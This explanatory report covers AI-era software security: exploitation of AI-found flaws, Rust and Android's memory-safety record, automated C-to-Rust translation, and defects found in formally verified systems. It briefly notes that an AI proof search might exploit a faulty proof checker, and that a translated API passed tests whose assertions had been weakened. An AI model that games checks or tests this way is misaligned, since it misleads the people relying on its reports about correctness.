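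Garrity also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Those 14 included only one of the 126 published flaws from Anthropic's project. He concludes that the danger has been exaggerated and that access to strong models probably helps defenders more than attackers. The low rate is reassuring about what happens after publication, but we can't tell from it how many of the fixed flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

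His data also end in June, when attackers were only beginning to use AI agents. Recorded Future (2026), which tracks cyber threats, judged that in the first half of the year AI had mostly helped attackers with methods they already used. By autumn, official warnings were more urgent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in late November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, and on 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide.

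The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. That suggests most of these attackers don't rely on secret flaws, so finding more zero-days does little to raise their costs. It may even lower those costs, as Rescorla feared, if attackers can learn from each published fix how to attack machines that don't have it yet.

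## How much do memory-safe languages achieve without proofs?

A memory-safe language prevents most memory-safety errors, whereas patching removes flaws one at a time after someone has found them. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) attributes roughly 70% of the reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows to memory-safety flaws in C and C++.

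Java and many other memory-safe languages use a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees memory that the program no longer needs. This takes time and memory that an operating-system kernel often can't spare. Rust doesn't need a garbage collector because its compiler works out in advance when to free each piece of memory. Rust code runs about as fast as C, so Rust has become the usual choice for replacing C code.

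### Ownership, borrowing and bounds checks

In Rust, every value has one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value. If the program moves the value to a new owner, the old one can no longer use it, so two parts of the program can't both free the same memory.

Other code can borrow a value through a reference. At any moment, a value may have any number of references that only read it, or a single reference that can change it, but not both. No reference may outlast the value it refers to. The part of the compiler that enforces these rules is the borrow checker, and it rejects this invented example:

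```rust
let mut names = vec![String::from("Ada")];
let first = &names[0];                 // borrow the first name
names.push(String::from("Grace"));     // change the list
println!("{first}");                   // use the borrowed name
```

If the list has no room for a second name, `push` moves the whole list to a larger block of memory and frees the old one. `first` would then refer to freed memory. The equivalent C++ program compiles, and it may pass its tests if the list has spare room. Rust's compiler rejects the program because `first` is still borrowing from the list when `push` changes it. It would reject the program even if the list always had room, so the rules also exclude some harmless programs. This is one reason translators often have to reorganize C code to make it compile in Rust.

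The compiler usually can't determine in advance whether a position in a list will be valid, since the position may come from a user. Rust therefore checks it while the program runs. If the program tries to read the tenth name in a list of two, it panics, meaning it stops in a controlled way instead of reading whatever is in memory past the end of the list.

### What "unsafe" code gives up

Some necessary code can't follow these rules, such as code that controls hardware or calls a C library. Rust programmers put it in a block marked "unsafe", where they can use memory addresses that the compiler hasn't checked and call functions whose safety it can't confirm. The compiler still enforces the other rules there, but the programmer is responsible for making sure these operations are valid.

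*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Reviewers therefore have much less code to examine for memory-safety errors than they would in C. But a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code uses, so the damage may appear outside that block.

Even a Rust program with no unsafe blocks of its own depends on unsafe code, because much of the standard library uses it behind safe functions. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several flaws that a Microsoft team found there with an AI system. Some of the library's unsafe code relied on a function it called not panicking. If such a function panics halfway through a change, the cleanup code may run on half-changed data and, for example, free the same memory twice. Other code relied on programmers' own implementations of a feature being correct,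 or on the underlying system. In some cases, a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger the error.

### Android's record

Android is the best evidence of what Rust achieves in practice. Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years, and in 2025 it fell below 20% for the first time. The counts show that there were fewer memory-safety flaws, which the share alone could not show because it also falls when other vulnerabilities become more common.

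Google achieved this by writing more and more of Android's new code in Rust, not by replacing the old code. By 2025, its developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in unsafe code that reads AVIF images, and Google fixed it before any public release.

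A single flaw is a small sample. If flaws occur at random, finding one in 5 million lines is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million (with 95% confidence), which would still be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If all of it is two years old, and its flaws stay hidden for four years on average (as Alexopoulos and colleagues found for C and C++ projects), people would have found only about 39% of them, and the true rate would be about 0.5 per million. Researchers and attackers have probably also searched the C code harder. But the rates differ by a factor of several hundred, so most of the difference is almost certainly due to the language.

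Rust did not slow the developers down either. They withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review. Many of the developers write both languages, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain this.

### Does old code grow safer with age?

Android's memory-safety flaws became rarer even as the total amount of C and C++ code grew. Google's (2024) explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and that the number left in old code shrinks exponentially as people find and fix them. Google cites the study of vulnerability lifetimes by Alexopoulos and colleagues.

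If a C program contains 1,000 vulnerabilities and its developers write all new code in Rust, about 480 of the old flaws will remain after three years and 300 after five, even if nobody rewrites the existing code. This assumes that people keep finding the flaws at the average rate in that study. At the same rate, Android's 223 flaws in 2019 would have fallen to about 107 in 2022. The actual number was 85, even though developers were still adding C and C++ code. People may find Android's flaws sooner than average, or its other protections may have helped.

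In a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, Google concludes that rewriting code becomes less worthwhile as the code ages. SecurityWeek reports that Google plans to make Rust work smoothly alongside existing C and C++ code instead of throwing that code away.

The discoveries of 2026 weaken part of this argument. The lifetime data include only vulnerabilities that somebody found, almost always with older tools. Flaws that those tools couldn't detect would be missing from the data and would not become rarer with age. If half of all flaws were of this type, about 54% of flaws would remain in ten-year-old code, rather than the 9% that the study's formula predicts.

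Nobody knows what proportion of flaws survives years of fuzzing, but Mythos Preview's discoveries in Firefox show that some do. Anthropic describes five attacks that a later model built from flaws in mature software, including one that takes over a Linux machine without any action by its user. A good test would be to have one model search old and new code in the same program and compare the number of flaws found per thousand lines.

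Still, old flaws don't justify writing new code in C, since every new line may add flaws that somebody will have to find later. The new discoveries mainly undermine the idea that old code is safe enough to leave alone. AI could also make old code safer faster than before if maintainers release the fixes, but so far they have released few. The cost of replacing the old code is therefore worth reconsidering.

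### Translating C into Rust automatically

Wallach, who manages DARPA's TRACTOR programme, mentions an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 per line. TRACTOR aims to automate the work. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the translations should match the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer. DARPA announced the programme in July 2024, and six teams began work in June 2025. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests their tools.

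An older tool, c2rust, converts C to Rust automatically, but nearly all of its output is unsafe Rust with the same memory-safety problems as the original. Language models write more natural code but make mistakes. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes an attempt to combine the two approaches by having a model rewrite the code in small steps while conventional program analysis guides and checks its changes.

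Intel's tool relies on a language model for the translation itself but controls everything around it. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, describe how it works:

1. Ordinary software works out which parts of the program depend on which, and starts with those that depend on nothing else.
2. A model translates one function or data structure at a time. It sees how the C code uses that part and the relevant Rust written so far.
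3. The compiler rejects any translation that contains unsafe code, and the model tries again.
4. The tool adds a wrapper through which the remaining C code can call the new Rust, and tests the mixed program.
5. When the model has translated everything, the tool removes the wrappers, which often need unsafe code themselves.

In August 2026, Intel reported results from translating 80 projects that Lincoln Laboratory had chosen because they use memory in ways that are hard to translate. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 73 of the translated projects passed all their tests, and 75 did when the model could see test results as it worked. Seeing test results raised GPT-5.4's total from 63 to 70. The projects were small, with 150 to 3,000 lines each, and some had only one test.

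Intel also translated a command-line program based on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. This time the researchers left out the tests to see how hard it would be to repair the result. The tool turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of safe Rust. It translated the program in 4,600 parts at an average of 55 cents each, or about $2,500 in total. The Rust version compiled, but the command `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. One mistake was that the program compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents. Both comparisons are memory-safe, so the compiler did not reject the wrong one.

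A person working with an AI coding agent repaired the program in eight hours, for another $6.50 in model fees. At $100 an hour, the total is about $3,300, or three cents per line. But the researchers had shown only that the program could run a benchmark script without crashing and that `git blame` gave exactly the right output on one repository. Most of the $1,000 per line in the industry estimate may go toward making sure everything else still works correctly.

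It isn't always clear which behaviour a translation should preserve. Wallach gives the example of a C program that copies a password into an eight-byte buffer and then checks it. A long enough input overwrites the variable that records whether the password was correct, which lets anyone in. A perfectly faithful translation would keep this flaw. Google's Gemini model translated the program without it, which is obviously better here, but in a large program it can be hard to tell a mistake from a feature that somebody depends on. Wallach thinks it is harder to produce evidence that two programs are equivalent than to translate one into the other.

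*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the largest machine translation so far, in which Claude translated 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from Zig in 11 days. Zig, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Bun's test suite contains a million assertions, or checks of a single expected result, and worked on the new version unchanged because it is written in TypeScript. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices (Willison, 2026), or 31 cents per line. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

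But the new code could still contain memory errors. In one place, Claude wrote code that passed memory to another library to close later, then freed that memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a library written in another language does with an address. A second copy of Claude, told to assume the code was wrong, caught the mistake.

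### What it costs to preserve behaviour

Bun had unusually thorough tests. Anthropic had more trouble when it moved its Messages API, which other programs use to send requests to Claude, from Python to Rust. Python is already memory-safe, and the company wanted to save processor time, not to fix vulnerabilities. But it still had to make sure that the new version behaved like the old one, as would anyone replacing a C library.

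Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week. At one stage, the new code passed about 98% of the tests, but when the engineers ran the old and new code on real production inputs, only about a quarter of the results matched. More than 100 assertions in the tests had also become weaker, so the new code could pass them even where it behaved differently from the old code.

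The two percentages measure different things. A test suite checks each case its authors thought of, usually once, while the comparison used the inputs that customers sent. One small difference that affects most responses could account for most of the mismatches. So the new version may have had only a few faults, but the test results didn't show how often customers would have run into them.

The engineers treated the old version as correct, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences in the new one. Testing and human review took months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). The finished version uses about 70% less processor time per request.

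This is a reason to be cautious about TRACTOR's results, since a translation that passes 99% of its tests may still fail often in use. One remedy is to write better tests. Intel had Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries, at a median cost of $4.20 each. The tests typically exercised 91% of the branches (the alternative paths a program can take) and were as useful to the translator as tests written by experts. But they record what the C code does when a model calls it, and other programs may use it in ways the model didn't try.

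### What safe Rust does not prevent

The most detailed record of the bugs that remain comes from uutils, a Rust version of the basic Linux commands for copying, deleting and listing files. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has included it since late 2025. In April 2026, Ubuntu's developer, Canonical, disclosed 44 vulnerabilities in uutils, most of them found in an outside audit. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* finds no memory-safety errors among them. The original C commands have had many such errors, including several in the previous two years.

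The largest group of flaws involved timing. The `install` command deleted an old file and then created a new one with the same name. Between the two steps, an attacker could use that name for a link to the system's password file, and the command would overwrite the password file. Rust's rules control how a program uses its own memory, but they can't stop another program from changing files on disk. Because of flaws like this, Ubuntu 26.04 still uses the C versions of the commands for copying, moving and deleting files.

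Other flaws came from Rust commands behaving differently from the originals. In the C version, `kill -1` means "send signal 1", and the user must still specify which program should receive it. The Rust version treated `kill -1` as an instruction to stop every program the user could see. The worst flaw let a local attacker run code with full control of the machine, because `chroot` loaded libraries from a folder the attacker could write to.

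Rust programs can still crash. The `sort` command panicked if a list of file names contained one that was not valid text, which would stop any automated job that used it. Wallach notes that in November 2025, a single call that panics when a value is missing led to an outage at Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic.

The compiler can be wrong too. In December 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude, while trying to prove that safe Rust meets its safety guarantee, had found several dozen cases in which the compiler accepted programs that break Rust's safety rules. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes a five-line example with no unsafe code. The program borrows an element of a two-dimensional array, but while calculating the element's second index, it moves the inner array elsewhere and frees it. The borrow checker doesn't detect that the move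 conflicts with the borrow, so the program ends up with a reference to freed memory.

Rust developers traced the flaw to 23 April 2019, when they switched on a new version of the borrow checker. It was still open on 3 December 2026, along with about 178 similar known problems. The practical danger is small because programmers are unlikely to write such code by accident, and an attacker normally controls the data a program receives, not its source code. The flaw matters more to anyone who runs code from strangers and relies on the compiler to keep it harmless. It also means that every claim that a Rust program is memory-safe, including a proof about its source code, depends on trusting the compiler.

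### Protecting C without rewriting it

Owners of C programs can also make memory-safety errors harder to exploit without changing the code. Compilers and operating systems have done this for years. They can place code and data at unpredictable addresses, prevent data from being run as code, and stop a program that jumps to an unexpected place. A sandbox limits what a program can do after an attacker has taken it over, but Wallach points out that Chrome uses sandboxing and still has security problems.

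Newer processors can detect many memory errors. With memory tagging, the processor gives each block of memory a four-bit tag and puts the same tag in the addresses that the program uses to reach the block. If the two tags don't match, the processor stops the program. There are only 16 tags, so if they are assigned at random, an address that strays into the wrong block has a one in 16 chance of matching. An attack that needs three such errors in a row would succeed about once in 4,096 attempts, and each failure would crash the program, which may alert its owner. But a tag covers a whole block, so it doesn't stop an overflow from one part of the block into another. An experimental design called CHERI is more exact because each address carries the limits of the memory it may reach.

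Such protections also help Rust code. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, puts inaccessible areas around large blocks. When the one Rust overflow reached such an area, the program crashed instead of corrupting its memory. This made the flaw impossible to exploit and helped the developers find it.

None of these measures removes the flaw, and an attacker may still be able to crash the program. But they cost far less than a rewrite and protect every library in a program, including unmaintained ones. They are probably the best first step for old C code, although memory tagging works only on new hardware. Apple includes it in the iPhone 17 and its M5 Macs, but most computers now in use will never have it.

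## How many defects remain in formally verified software?

A memory-safe language rules out one kind of error, while a proof can rule out every kind its specification covers. Researchers have tested how well such proofs work by attacking verified programs with the same methods they use on ordinary ones.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare verified and ordinary software fairly, researchers need to choose programs that do the same kind of job, search both equally hard, and count the same things as defects. Comparisons of defects per thousand lines of code rarely meet any of these conditions.

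Linux and the verified system seL4 are both operating-system kernels. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one run, the company's AI found and validated 948 flaws in Linux that let a local user gain extra privileges. Linux has roughly 40 million lines, so this is about 0.02 flaws per thousand lines. At that rate, seL4's 10,000 lines of verified code would contain about a quarter of one such flaw, so finding none would be unremarkable. But Qu's study of Linux covered 125,183 bug fixes of every kind, or about three per thousand lines. At that rate, seL4's verified code would have had about 31 bugs, and it would be extraordinary to find none. Neither calculation accounts for the fact that Linux controls thousands of devices, while seL4 leaves most of that work to other programs.

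Effort is even harder to match. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, argued on a mailing list that techniques should be compared by how reliable they make software for the same resources. The proof of seL4 took 20 person-years, and the same effort spent on expert testing would also have removed many bugs.

### Random testing of C compilers

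Yang, Chen and colleagues ran the fairest test so far in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They used one tool, Csmith, to test 11 compilers that are all supposed to do the same job.

Csmith generates random C programs that each print a number calculated from their variables. It avoids code whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so each program has a single correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran each compiled version. If one version printed a different number from the others, they could be fairly sure its compiler was wrong.

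Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced a wrong program without warning.

One of the 11 compilers tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. The researchers spent about six processor-years testing it and describe eight bugs that made it generate incorrect code. Six were in the unproved front end, which first interprets the C code. For example, CompCert mistranslated the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled program returned false.

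The other two bugs came from CompCert's mathematical model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction, so CompCert could generate an instruction that doesn't exist. Another tool rejected the instruction before it could run.

The researchers found no wrong-code bugs in the proved middle part of CompCert, which optimizes the program. They had designed Csmith to test this part in particular, and it found bugs in the same part of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs.

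CompCert performs fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer places for bugs. But this can't explain the whole difference in bugs, because Csmith found two wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM even with optimization switched off. Less testing of CompCert doesn't explain it either, since the researchers stopped testing each commercial compiler once they had found a few bugs. The test's main weakness is that Csmith didn't generate some common features of C, such as floating-point arithmetic, so it couldn't expose errors in handling them.

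### Three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three formally verified research programs that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers read the code, tested it and spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. They found no errors in the protocols but 16 bugs elsewhere.

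Eleven of the bugs were in or around the "shim layer", which connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Verdi crashed when a single read from the network returned only part of a request. It also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between those steps destroyed data.

One crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a proved function. The function called itself once for every entry that another server was missing. If that server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the program ran out of stack memory. The proof covered the function's result but not how much memory it needed.

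Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The researchers disabled its protection against repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included this requirement. In Chapar, a check tested the wrong variable and could never fail.

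The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that could crash its prover. When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the output before the crash message and reported that the program was verified. The build tool would then have accepted any program, even one with a false assertion.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, and every system had at least one. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have far more features and users. Still, proofs seem to have prevented protocol bugs, which mature, well-tested systems continue to have.

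Protocol errors made up only about 2% of the reported bugs in the same sample, so a proof of the protocol alone would prevent few of them. The largest groups of bugs were in data storage and management tools, and none of the three verified systems had verified equivalents of most of that code. A proof about a design rules out even fewer bugs if programmers then implement the design by hand. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes bugs in implementations of Raft, even though the protocol has a formal specification.

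### seL4's record

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in its verified code since it finished the main proof in 2009. Such a defect is any difference between what the code does and what the specification requires. The project runs hundreds of tests for every code change, and people have used the kernel in real products for more than a decade. This record is the developers' own report, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014.

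Verified versions have still exposed users to flaws. The July release notes from seL4 (2026) list two. On some 32-bit Arm processors, a program with certain permissions could crash the whole system by using an outdated reference to a page of memory. The developers rated this flaw critical, and it affected every earlier version. The other flaw let one program overwrite a processor register that belonged to another program. The proof had assumed that the code for managing the processor's cache and switching between programs was correct.

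These flaws don't contradict the claim that verified code has no defects, because the faulty operations were outside the proof. But a user whose machine crashed would probably count the crash as a defect in a verified kernel. Published records can therefore list fewer defects than users encounter.

seL4 also offers versions that nobody has fully verified, for other processors or with extra features. The same developers write them and they share much of the code, so they make a better comparison than Linux. The 2026 notes describe a flaw in one of them that let a virtual machine and its manager run their own code inside the kernel. seL4 (2024) fixed security flaws only in unverified parts or versions, and seL4 (2025) fixed another crash in an unverified one. Developers may also test these versions less, so the proof may not account for the whole difference.

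seL4 version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, followed an audit of the code that the proofs don't cover. The developers thank Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

### Verified cryptographic libraries

The encryption library HACL* has a similar record. Cryspen reports that in nine years the developers twice found errors in its specifications. Users more often found bugs in the C stubs, small pieces of unproved code that adapt the library to different machines. The stubs make up little more than 1% of the code, at 1,800 lines compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

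Cryspen's newer library, libcrux, is more controversial. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused decryption failures in Signal. Another let a counter return to zero and reuse a number that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

The other four were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", explains three of them. One concerns ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to *d* bits and later expands each shortened number *y* by calculating

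⌊(3329*y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(*d*−1). With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gives 832.

The program itself used the right formula. If Cryspen had tried to complete the proof that the program matched the specification, the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build settings made the checker accept that part without proof.

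The settings also hid a false lemma (an intermediate step in a proof). It stated that a function reading 12-bit numbers returned only 0 or 1, when it can return anything up to 4,095. The default build skipped this proof because it was slow to check, although Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified.

Cryspen wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. The three errors don't clearly disprove this, because Symbolic Software does not show that any of them made the program give a wrong answer. But they do show that Cryspen had described some code as verified when nobody had checked its proofs. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* reports that proofs are checked for 58.4% of the ML-KEM code in use. Symbolic Software sells audits of cryptographic software and has quarrelled publicly with Cryspen, but anyone can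 confirm the arithmetic.

### Flaws in the proof checkers

A faulty checker can accept a proof of something false. In August, Openwall (2026) warned of a flaw in Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every proof. The kernel could treat a value of one type as if it had another. *AI-Assisted Collatz Conjecture Disproof Fails, Exposing Critical Lean 4 Kernel Bug* describes how an AI-assisted attempt to disprove the Collatz conjecture, which concerns whole numbers, exposed a kernel error. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.2.

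A bug in a proof checker matters only if a proof depends on it, because the bug doesn't make a correct program misbehave. A person who writes a proof by hand is unlikely to rely on such a bug by accident. An AI model that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts is more likely to do so.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built two verified checkers for each proof format, so that an error in one would usually show up as a disagreement between them. But a mistake in the specification can affect both checkers. Independent reviewers found errors in specifications and trusted code that the agents' own tests had missed.

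Tools that translate a program into a prover's language can also introduce errors. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) argues that hax, which Cryspen uses to translate Rust for its prover, can change the meaning of the code.

### Where the defects were

The table sorts defects by cause. It includes those described above and the two from lean-zip, the verified compression program. "False assumption" covers errors in hardware models and in other things the proof assumed. The seL4 row includes only the July 2026 release.

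| Verified software | Wrong specification | False assumption | Unproved neighbouring code | Faulty or skipped checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (wrong code only) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| seL4, verified versions | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 26 | 4 |

Almost two-thirds of the 41 defects were in unproved code, often where it met the proved code. Ordinary testing can find many of these. A set of tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for these weak points detected 13 of their 16 bugs.

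None of the 41 involved proved code breaking a correct specification while every assumption held. This is partly a matter of definition, because a valid proof makes such a case impossible. But the result is still somewhat informative, because people searched hard for wrong behaviour of any kind. For instance, the agent that attacked lean-zip didn't know that the code was verified. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes removing the theorems and documentation beforehand so that the agent wouldn't give up early.

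Fonseca and colleagues offer a good explanation for the pattern. One programming mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary software, but a mistake in a proved component can cause a failure only if the specification or the checker also has a fault that hides that mistake.

### The best-tested software without proofs

The database SQLite still had vulnerabilities after extensive testing. Its developers say they maintain hundreds of lines of test code for every line of the library, and that their tests exercise every branch in its core. *The 'Mythos Moment'* describes it as so thoroughly tested that new bugs are surprising. Google's Big Sleep found vulnerabilities in it in 2024 and 2025, and finalists in DARPA's contest later found more.

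OpenSSL is a closer match for the verified cryptographic libraries. According to *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), people had audited it for more than two decades and fuzzed it for millions of processor-hours before AISLE's system found 12 flaws. One dated from the 1990s, before the project was called OpenSSL. But OpenSSL also handles certificates and network connections, which HACL* mostly doesn't, so the comparison favours HACL*.

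Curl is the best evidence that testing can come close to the results of proof. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes Mythos Preview's scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code. According to flyingpenguin's *Still No Evidence Mythos Better at Security Than Self-hosted LLMs*, the scan reported five vulnerabilities, and curl's developers accepted one, of low severity. Later reports from Anthropic led to a few more, all of low severity. However, few projects have had such careful maintainers for so long.

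Researchers can also measure what testing has missed by trying to prove well-tested code correct. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports that its proofs uncovered no unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, although they exposed some incorrect documentation and one function that gave wrong results. By contrast, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years when Anthropic had it prove properties of 123 open-source libraries. The Rust library may have been better tested, but Rust also makes such errors much harder to introduce. The flaws that Microsoft's AI system found in the Rust library were presumably in functions that nobody had proved, or arose under conditions that the proofs excluded.

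### Can a buyer inspect the specification?

A buyer learns little from the label "formally verified" without knowing what the developers proved. Keles argues that the label used to be more trustworthy because proofs were rare, and other experts reviewed them and built on them. He guesses that AI has increased the volume of "verified" software a thousandfold, to far more than experts can review. A buyer has to understand a proof's definitions to judge it, whereas anyone can check a bug report by rerunning its input.

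Those definitions are often wrong. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) tested the reference specifications in two collections of problems used to assess AI-written proofs and found errors in 16 of 189 (8.5%) and 18 of 161 (11.2%). *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a Lean benchmark, lists 80 entries with faulty specifications, including one that would have accepted a program that always returned an empty answer. These are small exercises that may have had less review than a commercial product, but AI-written specifications can be worse. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose formal versions of mathematical statements passed Lean's basic checks 89.5% of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5%.

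Cryspen replies that a proof greatly reduces what people have to inspect. A reviewer of HACL* can focus on the specifications, the stubs and the tools instead of looking for subtle arithmetic errors in 135,000 lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues also note that specifications are often shorter and simpler than programs. Reviewers can sometimes reuse their work, too. Anthropic's no-crash theorem, for example, has the same form for every entry point. But such a short statement leaves out most of what users want from a program, and a fuller specification takes longer to check.

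Software can do some of the inspection. *Certified Program Synthesis* ran each specification on known inputs and outputs, which exposed 13 of the errors in the first collection in nine minutes on a laptop. Another method is to break the program deliberately and check whether it still passes verification. When one IronFleet function was changed at random, it took 377 attempts on average to produce a version that passed verification with its protection against repeated requests disabled.

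*Vero* (2026) had AI agents try to prove that specifications were false or contradictory. They found 38 defects in nine of 43 collections of verified code. Claude found 33 and OpenAI's Codex found 30, including 25 that both found. If the two searches were independent, there would be about 33 × 30 / 25, or 40, such defects in total, leaving only about two undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because similar models tend to miss the same defects.

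This method finds specifications that require something impossible or untrue, which attempting a proof would also reveal. A specification that requires too little, like IronFleet's, is more dangerous because the proof succeeds and gives no sign of a problem. Reviewers therefore have to look for missing requirements as well as check the written ones.

Buyers can more easily find out whether anyone runs the proofs. Kobeissi found that Amazon's and Cryspen's verified cryptographic code had the same types of failure, but that the two projects differed greatly in how clearly they documented what they had proved and whether they automatically rechecked the proofs after each change.

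## What does a proof of existing software cost now?

For years, people judged the cost of verification by seL4, a kernel of roughly 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the ratio as 23 lines of proof per line of code. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the proof cost about $4 million, or $460 per line of C.

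Verifying a second kernel would have cost less, because about nine of the 20 person-years had gone into tools and libraries that later proofs could reuse, as seL4's developers reported in 2009. The other 11 person-years still come to about $250 per line of code. At that rate, verifying a library of 100,000 lines would cost $25 million. Hardly any open-source project could raise that much, and one that did would have to spend more whenever the code changed.

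The developers also designed seL4 with the proof in mind. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published proofs about software that other people had written without planning for verification. Researchers had long assumed that verified software had to be designed for proof from the start, because working out exactly what an old program was meant to do seemed impractical.

### Turning a fuzzing harness into a theorem

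Anthropic and the company Theorem avoided the question of what each program was for. They chose a requirement that suits almost any program, which is that no input should make it crash. Fuzzers already test this on some inputs through the OSS-Fuzz harnesses. Anthropic had Claude prove it for every input below a size limit, roughly as follows:

1. The harness and the library become one compiled program, *P*, for a RISC-V processor.
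2. The expected result of the fuzz test becomes a theorem about *P*.
3. Claude writes a proof in the language of the Rocq proof checker, and Rocq's kernel accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude can't complete the proof, it looks for an input that makes the program fail.
5. If it finds one, it patches the bug and resumes the proof on the patched program.

In simplified form, the theorem is:

for every input *d* smaller than 64 MB, run(*P*, *d*) = normal exit

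Here "run" means executing the program on a mathematical model of the processor and Linux. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so the proof can't check them one at a time. It needs statements about what is true at each point in the program, whatever the input.

Loops are usually the hard part, because the number of repetitions depends on the input. Suppose that `store_name`, the function from the first section, copied the name with a loop after checking that *n* is at most 16:

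```c
size_t i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    buf[i] = msg[i + 1];
    i = i + 1;
}
```

To prove that the writes stay inside the buffer, Claude could use the statement "*i* ≤ *n* and *n* ≤ 16". It is true at the start, when *i* is 0. The loop repeats only when *i* is less than *n*, so if the statement is true before a repetition, *i* is at most 15 and the write lands inside the 16-byte buffer. Adding 1 to *i* then leaves *i* at most *n*, so the statement is still true. A statement that every repetition preserves is called an invariant, and one invariant covers any number of repetitions.

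The reads also need *n* to be at most `msg_len - 1`, which this version never checks. Claude would get stuck here, and the missing condition would suggest trying a message whose first byte is 10, followed by only three more bytes. Running the program on that input would confirm the bug. Claude could then add the missing check and finish the proof.

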